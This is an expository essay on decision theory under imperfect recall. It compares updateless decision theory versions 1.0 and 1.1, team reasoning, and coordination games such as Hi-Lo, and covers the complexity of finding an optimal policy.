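1. Compare all the policies open to it, including those that randomize, by their ex ante expected utility.
2. Pick one with the highest value.
3. In each situation, take the action that this policy assigns to it.

In the Monday and Tuesday game, the procedure picks "right on both days", so the gap is zero.

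The two selves got stuck on the left because each compared only two policies, and the best one wasn't among them. Step 1 compares all the policies, however many actions they differ in. Comparing so many can itself be a problem, as discussed below.

An absentminded agent can't leave out the policies that randomize, because its best policy may be a random one, as the driver's was.

The procedure combines two ideas. The agent judges by its starting probabilities, and it chooses a policy instead of an action. In counterfactual mugging, only the tails self has a decision to make, so the first idea is enough. It isn't enough with the predictor described above, which turned heads and tails into another version of the Monday and Tuesday game:

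| | Counterfactual mugging | Heads-and-tails predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Update, then choose an action** | 0 | Possibly only 1 |
| **Keep the starting probabilities, choose an action** | 45 | Possibly only 1 |
| **Keep the starting probabilities, choose a policy** | 45 | 2 |

### Why the selves keep to the policy

If the selves all judge by U, nobody has to enforce the chosen policy. No local change improves a best policy, so a self that expects the others to follow it can't gain by departing from it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls a policy ε-optimal if its value is within some small amount ε of the best. If the agent can find only an ε-optimal policy, a self may gain by changing its action in its own situation, but by at most ε.

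A self that updates may have a reason to depart from the policy. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the tails self saves $10 by refusing to pay. But in Psy-Kosh's problem, a decider who has updated will still say "nay" as long as she trusts the others to say it too.

### Two copies with different numbers

In UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, an agent that makes an observation looks for the best action to take in response and doesn't compare whole policies. For each action, it considers what would follow, everywhere in the world, if its decision procedure responded to that observation with that action. When Dai described how the theory solved particular problems, he often wrote as if the agent picked the best complete mapping from observations to actions. He assumed that good individual choices would add up to this mapping, because the theory accounts for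 how the choices of an agent's different instances are connected, but he then found an apparent counterexample.

Omega has just copied the agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 has to work out what its choice implies about copy 2. Suppose that choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B then implies that copy 2 chooses B, so both options look worthless, although the copies could get $10 each by choosing differently. Suppose instead that choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, and choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options now look worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

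Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, puts the number aside and first compares the four possible mappings:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | A | $0 |
| **A** | B | $10 |
| **B** | A | $10 |
| **B** | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for best. The agent uses a fixed rule to pick one, say the mapping that assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2, and only then looks up the action for its own number. The other copy makes the same calculation and looks up the other action.

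McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formulas for both versions. UDT 1.0 assigns each action Y, taken in response to observation X, the expected utility

EU_X(Y) = the sum, over all possible histories E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here M(X, Y, E) is the agent's probability for history E if it responds to X with Y, and U(E) is the utility of that history. UDT 1.1 evaluates a whole mapping f from observations to actions:

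EU(f) = the sum, over all possible histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E).

The observation X doesn't appear in the second formula. The agent uses it only at the end, to look up its action.

The selves who go left on both days are in an equilibrium, though a poor one. The copies who both choose A have made a different mistake. Their choices aren't an equilibrium, because either copy could earn $10 for each of them by switching alone.

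### Selecting an equilibrium or reaching one

In the comments on Vladimir Slepnev's post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev and Abram Demski disagree about what UDT 1.1 adds. Demski thinks it selects a good equilibrium where UDT 1.0 might end up in a poor one. He has in mind the stag hunt, in which hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Slepnev thinks that UDT 1.1 instead makes more equilibria reachable, and offers two games to show the difference.

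In both games, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. In the first game, each wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. In the second, the experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does.

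The first game has a good and a bad equilibrium, but Slepnev says UDT 1.0 can solve it. The second has only one equilibrium, in which both players obey the experimenter, and he says it requires UDT 1.1. He has in mind an agent that tries to prove how much utility results if all its instances that make the same observation take the same action. In the first game, Alice and Bob make the same observation, so one proof covers both and shows that pressing button 2 is worth $200. In the second, the experimenter might tell Alice to press button 1. She can consider what happens if everyone with that instruction obeys, but Bob may have a different instruction, so she can't prove how much she will win. A UDT 1.1 agent can evaluate the mapping "press the button that the experimenter names" and prove that it is worth $500.

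Demski is puzzled by the second game because obeying seems better unless it makes the other player less likely to obey. If Bob obeys with probability q whatever Alice does, obeying is worth 100 + 400q to her and disobeying 100q. Slepnev answers that he prefers to consider only what the agents can prove, because nobody has formalized looser reasoning about how choices are connected.

The outcome of the second game depends heavily on the kind of proof the agent looks for. A commenter on Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* defines an agent that ranks its actions by the minimum utility it can prove each will yield. Such an agent would obey, because one obedient player is enough to guarantee $100, while disobeying guarantees nothing. But it could still fail in Dai's problem, where neither A nor B guarantees anything.

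Slepnev's first game also changes if Alice and Bob can tell which of them they are, for example because their rooms are different colours. They then make different observations, so a proof about one no longer covers the other. The game is then the Monday and Tuesday game with the payoffs multiplied by 100, and UDT 1.0 can no longer prove that button 2 is better. Each description therefore fits some games, since UDT 1.1 gives Dai's copies an equilibrium where they had none and moves the Monday and Tuesday selves from a poor equilibrium to a good one. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski writes that UDT 1.1 ensures the agent "can hunt stag with itself".

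Demski also asks whether UDT 1.1 is basically a way of breaking ties. Slepnev replies with a version of Dai's problem in which both copies prefer one of the two winning combinations. For example, each copy might get $12 if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, but $10 if they do the reverse. This removes the tie, but a UDT 1.0 agent still can't prove what choosing A would earn.

Slepnev complains that later theories, including functional decision theory, went back to UDT 1.0. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a function that the agent's copies also compute. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) differs from Slepnev in its reading of the theory. On its reading, the agent chooses the best decision rule, not the best action, which would bring the theory closer to UDT 1.1.

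### Would the right beliefs be enough?

One defence of UDT 1.0 is that Dai's problem reveals a fault in the copies' beliefs and not in the theory. The theory leaves open how the agent arrives at the probabilities M, so a designer could give the copies these beliefs:

| | What it expects if it chooses A | What it expects if it chooses B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1** | The other chooses B: $10 | The other chooses B: $0 | A |
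| **Copy 2** | The other chooses A: $0 | The other chooses A: $10 | B |

Each copy picks the action it considers best, and both get $10. Critics called this cheating because a designer who chooses the beliefs freely can make a UDT 1.0 agent do anything, including the worst thing possible. The defence needs a general method of forming beliefs that produces the right ones without being given the answer beforehand.

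In reply, the defender proposed three conditions on the agent's beliefs. The agent must be certain what each of its actions would lead to. Its prediction for the action it takes must come true, and its prediction for any other action must match what would happen if someone interfered with its procedure to change that one output. In Dai's problem, exactly two sets of beliefs meet these conditions, and both lead the copies to choose differently.

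However, the conditions in effect require each copy to know the other's actual choice and treat it as fixed, as in a Nash equilibrium. They work in Dai's problem because every equilibrium without randomization there is a best policy. In the Monday and Tuesday game, they also allow both selves to expect left and go left. The defender wasn't optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general. Even in Dai's problem, someone has to choose between the two acceptable sets of beliefs and give both copies the same one, which in effect means choosing a policy for the pair.

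### Binding, remembering and recalculating

An agent can bind its selves at the start to make sure they follow the policy, even if they update. In counterfactual mugging, a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing would make the tails self hand over $10. In the Monday and Tuesday game, a penalty of more than 1 for going left makes right the better choice whatever each self expects the other to do. If the selves respond to the penalty by going right, the agent never incurs it.

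Sometimes the agent needs to bind only some of its selves. If the Tuesday self knows that the Monday self has to go right, it will go right too, since that is worth 2 instead of 0. With ten selves, binding one to go right weakens the trap but doesn't remove it. The payoff for "all left" is now out of reach, so the others no longer lose anything by switching to right, but if two or more of them are going left, none of them gains by switching alone.

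An agent that can't bind itself may still be able to remember the policy it chose. It can forget what it did on Monday and still remember that it decided to go right on both days, as the driver remembers what he decided in the bar. McAllister points out that a UDT 1.1 agent doesn't need to calculate expected utility again as long as it remembers the best mapping. The memory doesn't force a self to comply, but it gives that self a reason to expect the others to comply. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of such compliance as something like "cooperating with your past self", which it places outside decision theory.

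Dai's copies have no earlier choice of policy to remember, because Omega gave no warning before making them. Each must work out for itself which policy would have been best. "Choosing at the start" here means using only the starting information, even if the agent does the calculation much later.

The selves must then all choose the same mapping, so they need a common rule for breaking ties. "Choose the best mapping that gives me A" fails for Dai's copies, because both will choose A. "Choose the best mapping that gives copy 1 A" works. If each copy picks one of the two best mappings at random, their actions differ only half the time, so each copy's expected payoff is $5. With three copies and three options, where all the choices must differ, six mappings tie for best and independent random picks succeed 6/27 of the time, or about 22%. With ten copies and ten options, they succeed about 0.04%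 of the time.

A rule such as "take the first in alphabetical order" also requires the selves to use the same names for their options. This can be an obstacle for AI systems that have to cooperate with partners they didn't train with. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) consider players who can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for their actions and observations. They note that systems trained independently through self-play often learn incompatible policies.

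Even with common labels, the selves need the same starting probabilities. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that it is reasonable to assume one agent's selves share them, but not that separate agents do. Separate agents who each set aside what they have learned may still have different starting probabilities, and so choose incompatible policies.

### When estimates differ slightly

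The selves can lose the whole payoff if their estimates differ slightly. Suppose that going right on both days is worth 1.001 instead of 2. The Monday self estimates this value at 1.002 and concludes that the best policy is to go right. The Tuesday self estimates it at 0.999 and concludes that the best policy is to go left. Neither estimate is off by more than 0.002, but the agent gets 0 instead of 1.001.

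Jessica Taylor examines this problem in *Buridan's ass in coordination games* (2018). Two players get 1 if both choose X, u if both choose Y, and 0 if they differ. The value of u is between 0 and 2. Each player sees a separate reading of u, which may be off by up to ε. They can agree on policies beforehand, but can't communicate after seeing their readings.

The obvious policy is to choose Y if the reading is above 1 and X otherwise. If u is exactly 1, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side, so the players choose differently half the time and their expected utility is only 0.5. Taylor proves that, however small ε is, no pair of policies can guarantee more than max(1, u) − 0.5 for every u if the players randomize independently or not at all.

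The proof looks at the probability that player 1 chooses Y, which changes continuously with u because a slight change in u only slightly changes the distribution of readings:

- If player 1 chooses Y at least half the time when u is 0, the players get at most 0.5 in that case.
- If player 1 chooses Y at most half the time when u is 2, they get at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 in that case.
- Otherwise the probability is below 1/2 when u is 0 and above 1/2 when u is 2, so it must be exactly 1/2 for some value in between. At that value the players match only half the time, whatever player 2 does.

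The players can get a better guarantee if they also see the same random number R, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 after u is settled. Each chooses Y if R is below a threshold that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the reading goes from 1 − √ε to 1 + √ε. Their readings differ by at most 2ε, so their thresholds differ by at most √ε, and they make different choices only if R falls between the two thresholds. This guarantees at least max(1, u) − 2√ε − ε. If ε is 0.0001, they make different choices at most 1% of the time and fall short of max(1, u) by at most about 0.02.

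These guarantees are for the worst value of u, which may be rare. If u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 and ε is 0.01, players who choose Y when their reading is above 1 will choose differently from each other in only about one game in 300. Taylor notes that players who have probabilities for u don't need to randomize. Her guarantee is more useful when an adversary chooses u, or when the players can't assign probabilities to its values.

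### Why a shared random device can't beat the best policy

Taylor's players benefit from shared randomness because they want a guarantee for every value of u. An agent that maximizes ex ante expected utility can't use a shared random device to do better than its best policy, if it acts at most once in each situation and nothing in the environment responds to its use of the device. If the device picks one of several policies for all the selves to follow, the agent's expected utility is the average of U over those policies, weighted by the device's probabilities. That average can't be higher than the highest U among them.

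For example, the Monday and Tuesday selves might both go right if a shared coin lands heads and both go left if it lands tails. This is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is twice as much as tossing a separate coin each day but less than always going right. In Dai's problem, a shared coin could decide which copy chooses A. The copies would then get $10 every time, the same as with a fixed tie-breaking rule.

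With fresh random draws, the absentminded motorway driver can get an expected utility of at most 4/3. He can do better if a sign at one exit shows heads and a sign at the other shows tails, with the order decided by chance. If he continues on heads and leaves on tails, he gets home half the time and takes the dangerous first exit otherwise, so his expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. The signs help him act differently at two exits he otherwise couldn't tell apart. *Why Be Random?* argues that private randomness can also benefit an agent with limited memory, even if the agent can work out the best action without effort.

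Shared randomness can also help a team against an opponent. *Dicey Games*, by Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, gives an example in which three players and the Devil each say "heads" or "tails" at the same time, and the team wins if all four agree. The team wins 1/8 of the time if the players toss separate coins, and half the time if they all use the same coin. A Devil who knows the team's policy could always beat "everyone says heads", but he can't predict the shared coin. The argument about averages doesn't apply here, because the Devil's best reply depends on whether the team uses the coin.

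### When other selves may not follow the policy

In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev first claims that a player in a game with a shared utility function can use updateless decision theory without assuming that the other players do. A commenter objects that the player still has to assume they do, even if the assumption is justified. Slepnev accepts the correction and says his view of the idea keeps changing.

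The assumption matters because a self that expects the others to depart from the policy may do better by departing too. For instance, the Monday self should go right only if it thinks the probability that the Tuesday self will go right is above the 1/3 threshold derived earlier.

If the agent can foresee that some of its selves may not follow a policy, it should take this into account when choosing one. Suppose it can start a repair on Monday and finish it on Tuesday. A finished repair is worth 2, a half-finished one −20, and no repair 1. If the agent always does what it plans, it should start. But if it will fail to finish 10% of the time, starting is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, which is less than the 1 it gets by not starting. Starting is worthwhile only if the agent is more than about 95.5% likely to finish.

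Old habits can also make a new policy hard to adopt. Suppose an agent that has gone left on both days for years decides to go right from now on. On Monday it remembers the decision but isn't sure it will go right on Tuesday. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that it will, going right on Monday is worth 0.8 and going left 0.6, so it should go right. If it thinks the chance is 30%, going right is worth 0.6 and going left 0.7, so it should go left again.

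## Can the selves coordinate without a plan made at the start?

An agent with a habit of going left should go right on Monday only if it is confident enough that it will also go right on Tuesday. A policy chosen at the start can give it that confidence, but other methods of coordination might too. Economists and philosophers have studied these methods mostly for separate people who want the same outcome, and some methods suit the selves of one agent better than others.

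### Where ordinary reasoning stops

Economists call the Monday and Tuesday game *Hi-Lo*. In their version, two players choose Hi or Lo instead of right or left. *Team Reasoning* (Karpus and Gold, 2016) uses the same payoffs.

Nearly everyone thinks Hi is the rational choice, but it's hard to say why. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) describes a vicious circle. Each player has a reason to choose Hi only if she has a reason to expect the other to choose it, and the other is in the same position. However long they reason about each other, neither finds a reason to prefer Hi.

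Gold and Colman call one attempt to break the circle a fallacy. It assumes that a player who knows nothing about the other's choice should treat it as a coin toss, which gives Hi an expected payoff of 1 and Lo 0.5. They object that the other player can follow the same argument and would then choose Hi for certain, which contradicts the assumption that she is equally likely to choose either.

The argument does at least give the right answer in Hi-Lo. It can fail in other games with a shared payoff. Suppose that going right on Monday and left on Tuesday is worth −10 instead of 0:

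| | Tuesday: right | Tuesday: left |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday: right** | 2 | −10 |
| **Monday: left** | 0 | 1 |

If each self treats the other's choice as a coin toss, the Monday self expects −4 from going right and 0.5 from going left, so it goes left. The Tuesday self expects 1 from going right and −4.5 from going left, so it goes right, and their shared payoff is 0.

*Cognitive hierarchy theory*, a psychological model of how people play games, starts from the same calculation. A level-1 player responds to someone who chooses at random, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on. In Hi-Lo, everyone at level 1 or above chooses Hi. In the game with the −10, two level-2 selves go right on Monday and left on Tuesday, which is the worst outcome. Two level-3 selves get 0 again, and the results keep alternating as the level rises.

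### Payoff dominance as an extra principle

If the usual assumptions can't select the better equilibrium, one could add an assumption that does, such as the *payoff-dominance principle* that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988. Under this principle, if one equilibrium is better for all the players than any other, rational players choose it.

The principle is appealing when the players share one utility function. Nobody has to give anything up, and the players can see which equilibrium is best without knowing any game theory. A player who accepts the principle and expects the others to follow it also has an ordinary reason to follow it herself.

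But the same is true of worse principles. If everyone accepted the rule "both choose Lo", each player would have a reason to follow it. Something has to explain why rational players would expect each other to use the better rule. Gold and Colman say that the principle doesn't explain this, and that Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded it as a temporary workaround.

Harsanyi later gave up the principle because of an argument by Robert Aumann about the stag hunt. In Aumann's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Suppose they meet beforehand and agree to hunt stag. A hunter who secretly plans to hunt hare would also want this agreement, since she gets 8 if the other keeps it and 7 if he doesn't. So a hunter's agreement is no evidence that she will hunt stag.

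This argument doesn't apply to the Monday and Tuesday selves. A Monday self that planned to go left would want the Tuesday self to go left too, so it would have no reason to promise to go right. The principle is still open to the complaint that it is an unexplained addition, and it doesn't select between two equilibria that are equally good, as with Dai's two copies.

### Asking what we should do

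Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a different answer, called *team reasoning*. While an ordinary player asks what she should do given what she expects of the others, a team reasoner asks what *we* should do. She looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group and, if there is exactly one, does her part in it, which in Hi-Lo means choosing Hi.

UDT 1.1 uses much the same calculation as team reasoning, but it starts with one agent whose policy is divided among many situations rather than with many agents who think of themselves as one.

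Gold and Colman show that players in Hi-Lo can't solve their coordination problem by caring more about each other. Suppose each player gives weight λ to her own payoff and 1 − λ to the other's. Both payoffs are always the same number x, so the weighted sum is λx + (1 − λ)x = x, and the game hasn't changed. Even perfect altruists can get stuck on Lo. The selves of one agent already share all their goals, but they lack a way of choosing as a unit.

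A team reasoner must still consider whether the others are reasoning the same way. Bacharach's theory includes a probability ω that any given player thinks as a member of the team. In the Monday and Tuesday game, suppose that a self goes left whenever it doesn't think this way. A self that does might compare two rules for team reasoners. "Go right" has an expected payoff of 2ω, because it succeeds only if the other self is also a team reasoner, and "go left" has a payoff of 1, so the self should go right if ω is above 1/2.

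However, this leaves out the occasions when the self fails to think as part of the team. The rule "go right when reasoning as a team" is worth 2ω² + (1 − ω)² ex ante, which is more than 1 only if ω is above 2/3. If ω is 0.6, a team reasoner expects 1.2 from going right, but the rule is worth only 0.88 ex ante. A team whose members update can therefore still choose the wrong rule, as the deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem do when they say "yea".

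In Sugden's more cautious version, players reason as a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too, perhaps from a public announcement or an existing convention. In his later work, a convention doesn't have to be the best one available, as long as it gives each player more than she could guarantee by herself. A self in the Monday and Tuesday game can guarantee 2/3 by going right with probability 1/3. Going left on both days yields 1, so it can count as a solution on this view. Gold and Colman accept that this version no longer singles out the best outcome.

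### One person as a team

Natalie Gold has applied team reasoning to one person's choices over time. Decision theorists can model a person as a series of "timeslices", each of which chooses for itself and may have its own preferences. These timeslices can form a team, as several people can. Someone may pour another drink if they ask "what should I do this evening?" but may decline it if they ask "how should I drink this year?"

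If an agent's selves disagree about what is good, like those of Strotz's impatient planner, the team first needs a goal of its own. The Monday and Tuesday selves are an easier case because they already share a goal and only have to start thinking as a unit.

Critics can object that team reasoning assumes the coordination it is meant to explain. Under team reasoning, a player should choose Hi if she knows that the other player is a team reasoner. But if she knew that, she would also know that he would choose Hi, and Hi would then be her best choice by ordinary reasoning too.

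The objection is only partly right. Two players who know each other to be team reasoners have only one answer, whereas they would still face two equilibria if they only knew each other to be rational in the ordinary sense. But we can't use team reasoning to show that a rational player must think as part of a team, and Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show this. Instrumental rationality is about pursuing goals well, so we have to know which agent has the goals before we can say what is rational. Bacharach thought that people come to identify with a group through a psychological process, and Sugden thought that they may choose to but don't have to.

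Philosophers also disagree about whether, within a single person, the whole person or the timeslice (the person at one moment) comes first. Derek Parfit held that rationality belongs to the timeslice, although morality may require the timeslice to do what is best for the whole person. Christine Korsgaard argued that anyone with projects that last over time has reason to put the whole person first. This dispute matters less when the selves share one utility function, because the timeslice and the whole person then want the same thing.

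Donald Regan raised a similar problem for moral theory in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Agents who each do as much good as they can, given what the others do, can still produce a worse outcome than they could have achieved together. Regan proposed that each agent find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave.

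The last condition matters when some of the selves are unreliable. Suppose the Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday selves share a payoff of 3 if all of them go right, 2 if exactly two do, 0 if only one does and 1 if none does. If the Wednesday self always goes left out of habit, the other two should both go right and get 2. If the Tuesday self also always goes left, the Monday self should go left too, because going right alone would get 0 instead of 1. A self that simply did its part in the best plan for all three would go right in both cases.

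Gold and Colman point out that Regan's agents have already adopted a moral goal, and that we lack an explanation of why a rational agent should do so. Selves with a shared utility function don't need that explanation. Their difficulty is that each has to find out whether the others are cooperating while the others are trying to find out whether it is.

### Conventions, messages and experience

Drivers coordinate every day without working out a joint plan. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) compares two situations. When drivers meet head-on, they succeed if both keep left or both keep right, and a population that learns from repeated encounters will settle on one side. When drivers meet at an intersection, they succeed if one goes and the other stops. If nothing distinguishes the two drivers, the population settles into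 a pattern where half go and half stop, and they succeed only half the time.

A traffic light helps drivers coordinate by showing them different colours. The rule "go on green, stop on red" then works every time, and the reverse rule would work just as well. The numbers on Dai's copies can serve the same purpose once the copies have a convention for using them.

Experience can also preserve a bad pattern. Suppose the Monday and Tuesday agent plays every week, and each self responds to how often the other has gone right so far. If both selves went right in four of the first ten weeks, each expects the other to go right with probability 40%. That is above the threshold of 1/3, so both go right from then on. If they went right in only three of those weeks, both go left from then on.

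A message can break such a habit. Suppose the Monday self goes right and leaves a note saying so, which survives until Tuesday with probability r. If the Tuesday self goes right when it finds the note and left when it doesn't, the expected payoff is 2r, so the agent gains if the note survives more than half the time. The Tuesday self can trust the note, since the Monday self has nothing to gain by misleading it. But a note about Monday's choice is a form of memory, so allowing one changes the game.

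Abram Demski suggests in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that agents need to learn which equilibrium they are in, from real or imagined games. An updateless agent chooses its policy without looking at such experience, so it has little basis for predicting other agents. But repeating a game usually creates many more equilibria, some of them very bad.

### Random revisions

Jessica Taylor, whose theorem about memoryless agents appears above, has proposed a way for the selves to reach the best policy while each changes only its own action. It resembles Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a large set of possibilities through a long series of random steps.

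The players first go through many practice rounds. In each round, a shared random number selects one player. That player usually repeats its last action but sometimes picks a new one at random, less often if the last payoff was high. The others repeat their last actions.

To apply this to Monday and Tuesday, let b be a number above 1. If the last payoff was U, the selected self reconsiders with probability 1/b^U and then picks left or right with equal probability. When both selves go left, U is 1, so one of them switches with probability 1/(2b) in each round. The choices then differ and U is 0, so the selected self always reconsiders. The next change is equally likely to bring both selves to the right or both back to the left. Once both go right, U is 2, and the chance that one of them switches is only 1/(2b²). The selves therefore leave the better equilibrium b times less often than the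 worse one:

| b | Long-run share of rounds with both right | Long-run average utility | Average rounds to get from both left to both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 89.3% | 1.875 | 44 |
| **100** | 99.0% | 1.990 | 404 |
| **1,000** | 99.9% | 1.999 | 4,004 |

Taylor proves that this works in every common-payoff game with finitely many players and actions. If the selves become reluctant enough to change after a good result, their long-run expected utility gets arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof shows that the long-run frequency of each combination of actions depends only on its payoff and rises with it.

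The guarantee puts no limit on how long the players must wait. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that players who rarely explore may take a very long time to find the best outcome. In the table, each tenfold increase in b brings the average utility closer to 2 but makes the escape take about ten times as long.

Having more selves makes this worse. Suppose ten selves get 2 if all go right, 1 if all go left and 0 otherwise. With b at 1,000, they take about 7,000 rounds on average to get from "all left" to "all right". Twenty selves take more than two million. Even then, they all go right only about 49% of the time, because they also keep trying the more than one million combinations that give 0. To go right together more often, they need a larger b.

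Taylor suggests that the practice rounds could be real past games or games that the players simulate. If one agent's selves simulate the games separately, they must all use the same random numbers to get the same history. In effect, they choose a joint policy by random search. When both selves are going left, a self that reconsiders isn't maximizing expected utility in that round, because switching can only lower the payoff from 1 to 0.

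The method doesn't extend well to players with different goals. Taylor notes that it leads to mutual betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

### What people do in the laboratory

Virtually everyone chooses Hi in experiments on Hi-Lo, according to Gold and Colman, citing Bardsley and colleagues (2010), who tested versions in which matching on Hi paid 10 and matching on Lo paid either 9 or 1. It's much harder to tell how people decide, because, as *Testing team reasoning* (2022) points out, cognitive hierarchy theory can explain the choice as well as team reasoning can. Even when Lo pays 9, someone who assumes the other player chooses by coin toss expects 5 from Hi and 4.5 from Lo.

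A later experiment by Bardsley and Ule separated the two explanations by varying what people lost if they failed to coordinate. As in the game with the −10, such losses can make the best reply to a random partner differ from the best joint plan. The results fitted team reasoning better, although some behaviour in harder tasks looked like a reply to a random partner.

People do much worse in a game where effort is costly and the least hardworking member decides the result. In their study *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students choose effort levels from 1 to 7, without communicating. Crawford gives the payoff in each round as

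$0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort) + $0.60.

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the experimenters normally announced only the lowest effort.

Everyone choosing the same level is a strict equilibrium, whichever level it is, and 7 is the best level for all. Yet within ten rounds 72% of the students had dropped to 1. The risk of choosing 7 may explain this. If the others will all choose either 7 or 1, a player should choose 7 only if the chance that nobody chooses 1 is above 50%. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, that requires each of the other 14 to choose 7 with a probability above 95%.

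These players didn't share one utility function, because each paid for her own effort. The experimenters also ran a version without this cost. Everyone in a group then received the same amount, $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group plus $0.60, which made it a common-payoff game. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the cost returned, 84% fell to the lowest possible effort within five rounds, despite their earlier success.

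The version without costs is encouraging for agents with one shared goal, but it's an easy test. Choosing 7 could never lower anyone's payoff there, so the bad equilibria existed only because a player who switched alone would gain nothing. The Monday and Tuesday game is harder because a self that goes right alone lowers the payoff.

Small groups also behaved differently. With the cost in place, 90% of students who kept the same partner reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. Crawford thinks that students with fixed partners may have chosen partly to influence what their partner would do later. The Monday self can't influence the Tuesday self this way if the Tuesday self forgets Monday.

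## What if the best policy is too hard to find at the start?

Choosing a whole policy at the start removes the gap only if the agent can find the best one. Comparing every possible policy soon becomes impossible, and an agent that has learned little may also judge them badly.

### Counting the policies

Suppose an agent takes one of two actions at each step and then sees one of two signals. Each series of signals it may have seen so far is a separate situation, so there is one situation before the first signal, two after the first, four after the second, and so on. The table leaves out policies that randomize.

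| Steps | Situations | Policies | Time to check them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 7 | 128 | Less than a millionth of a second |
| **5** | 31 | About 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| **6** | 63 | About 9.2 × 10^18 | 292 years |
| **10** | 1,023 | 2^1,023, or about 9 × 10^307 | About 3 × 10^291 years |

In an earlier example, backward induction found the best of 2^1,023 policies with 1,023 comparisons. That method fails if predictors can respond to the whole policy, and then there is no general shortcut. For any policy, there is a possible environment that gives a utility of 1 for exactly that policy and 0 for all others. An agent that can only try policies one at a time learns nothing from the zeros about which remaining policy to try next.

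Even describing such an environment takes a lot of information, because the probability of each signal may depend on the signals so far and on the entire policy. Three steps require 7 × 128 = 896 probabilities, and five require about 67 billion.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems.

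Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved that, given the full game tree, it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee herself a given payoff. A guest-list puzzle shows why. A host has many conditions, each about three people, such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Cara comes". Chance picks one condition, and the host asks the agent about the three people in it, one at a time. The agent forgets each question and answer before the next. Its payoff is 1 if its answers make at least one part of the condition true, and 0 otherwise.

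Each name is a situation, so a policy without randomization is a guest list. Its ex ante expected utility is the share of the conditions that the list meets. Some policy has an expected utility of 1 only if some guest list meets every condition, and deciding whether such a list exists is one of the best-known NP-complete problems.

The problem stays hard even if the agent accepts an approximate answer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any fixed ε below 1/8, it is still NP-complete to distinguish games in which some policy reaches a target payoff from games in which every policy falls short of it by at least ε. The guest list shows why 1/8 matters. If the agent tosses a coin for each person, a condition fails only when all three of its parts go wrong, which happens one time in eight, so the agent already gets 7/8 on average and only the remaining 1/8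 is hard to get.

Deciding whether the agent can reach the target exactly is complete for a class called ∃R. This class contains the questions of whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities, and it is at least as hard as NP. An absentminded agent's best policy may use irrational probabilities, which a computer can't write out in full.

It is easier to find some equilibrium among the selves:

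| What the agent looks for | Precision | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **A policy that reaches a target** | Exact | ∃R-complete |
| **A policy that reaches a target** | Within ε, even for a fixed ε below 1/8 | NP-complete |
| **An evidential equilibrium** | Very fine | PLS-complete |
| **A causal equilibrium** | Very fine | CLS-complete |
| **Either kind of equilibrium** | Coarse | Polynomial time |

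Problems in PLS always have a solution because a search that keeps improving among finitely many options must eventually stop, though the search may take impractically long. CLS is the counterpart for continuous quantities, and researchers believe it is strictly easier. The PLS-completeness and polynomial-time results for evidential equilibria assume a fixed limit on the number of actions in each situation.

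"Coarse" means that the running time may grow as a power of 1/ε. Each further decimal place multiplies the work by a constant factor, so a method that is quick for three places may be infeasible for thirty. "Very fine" means that the method must be feasible for thirty places too.

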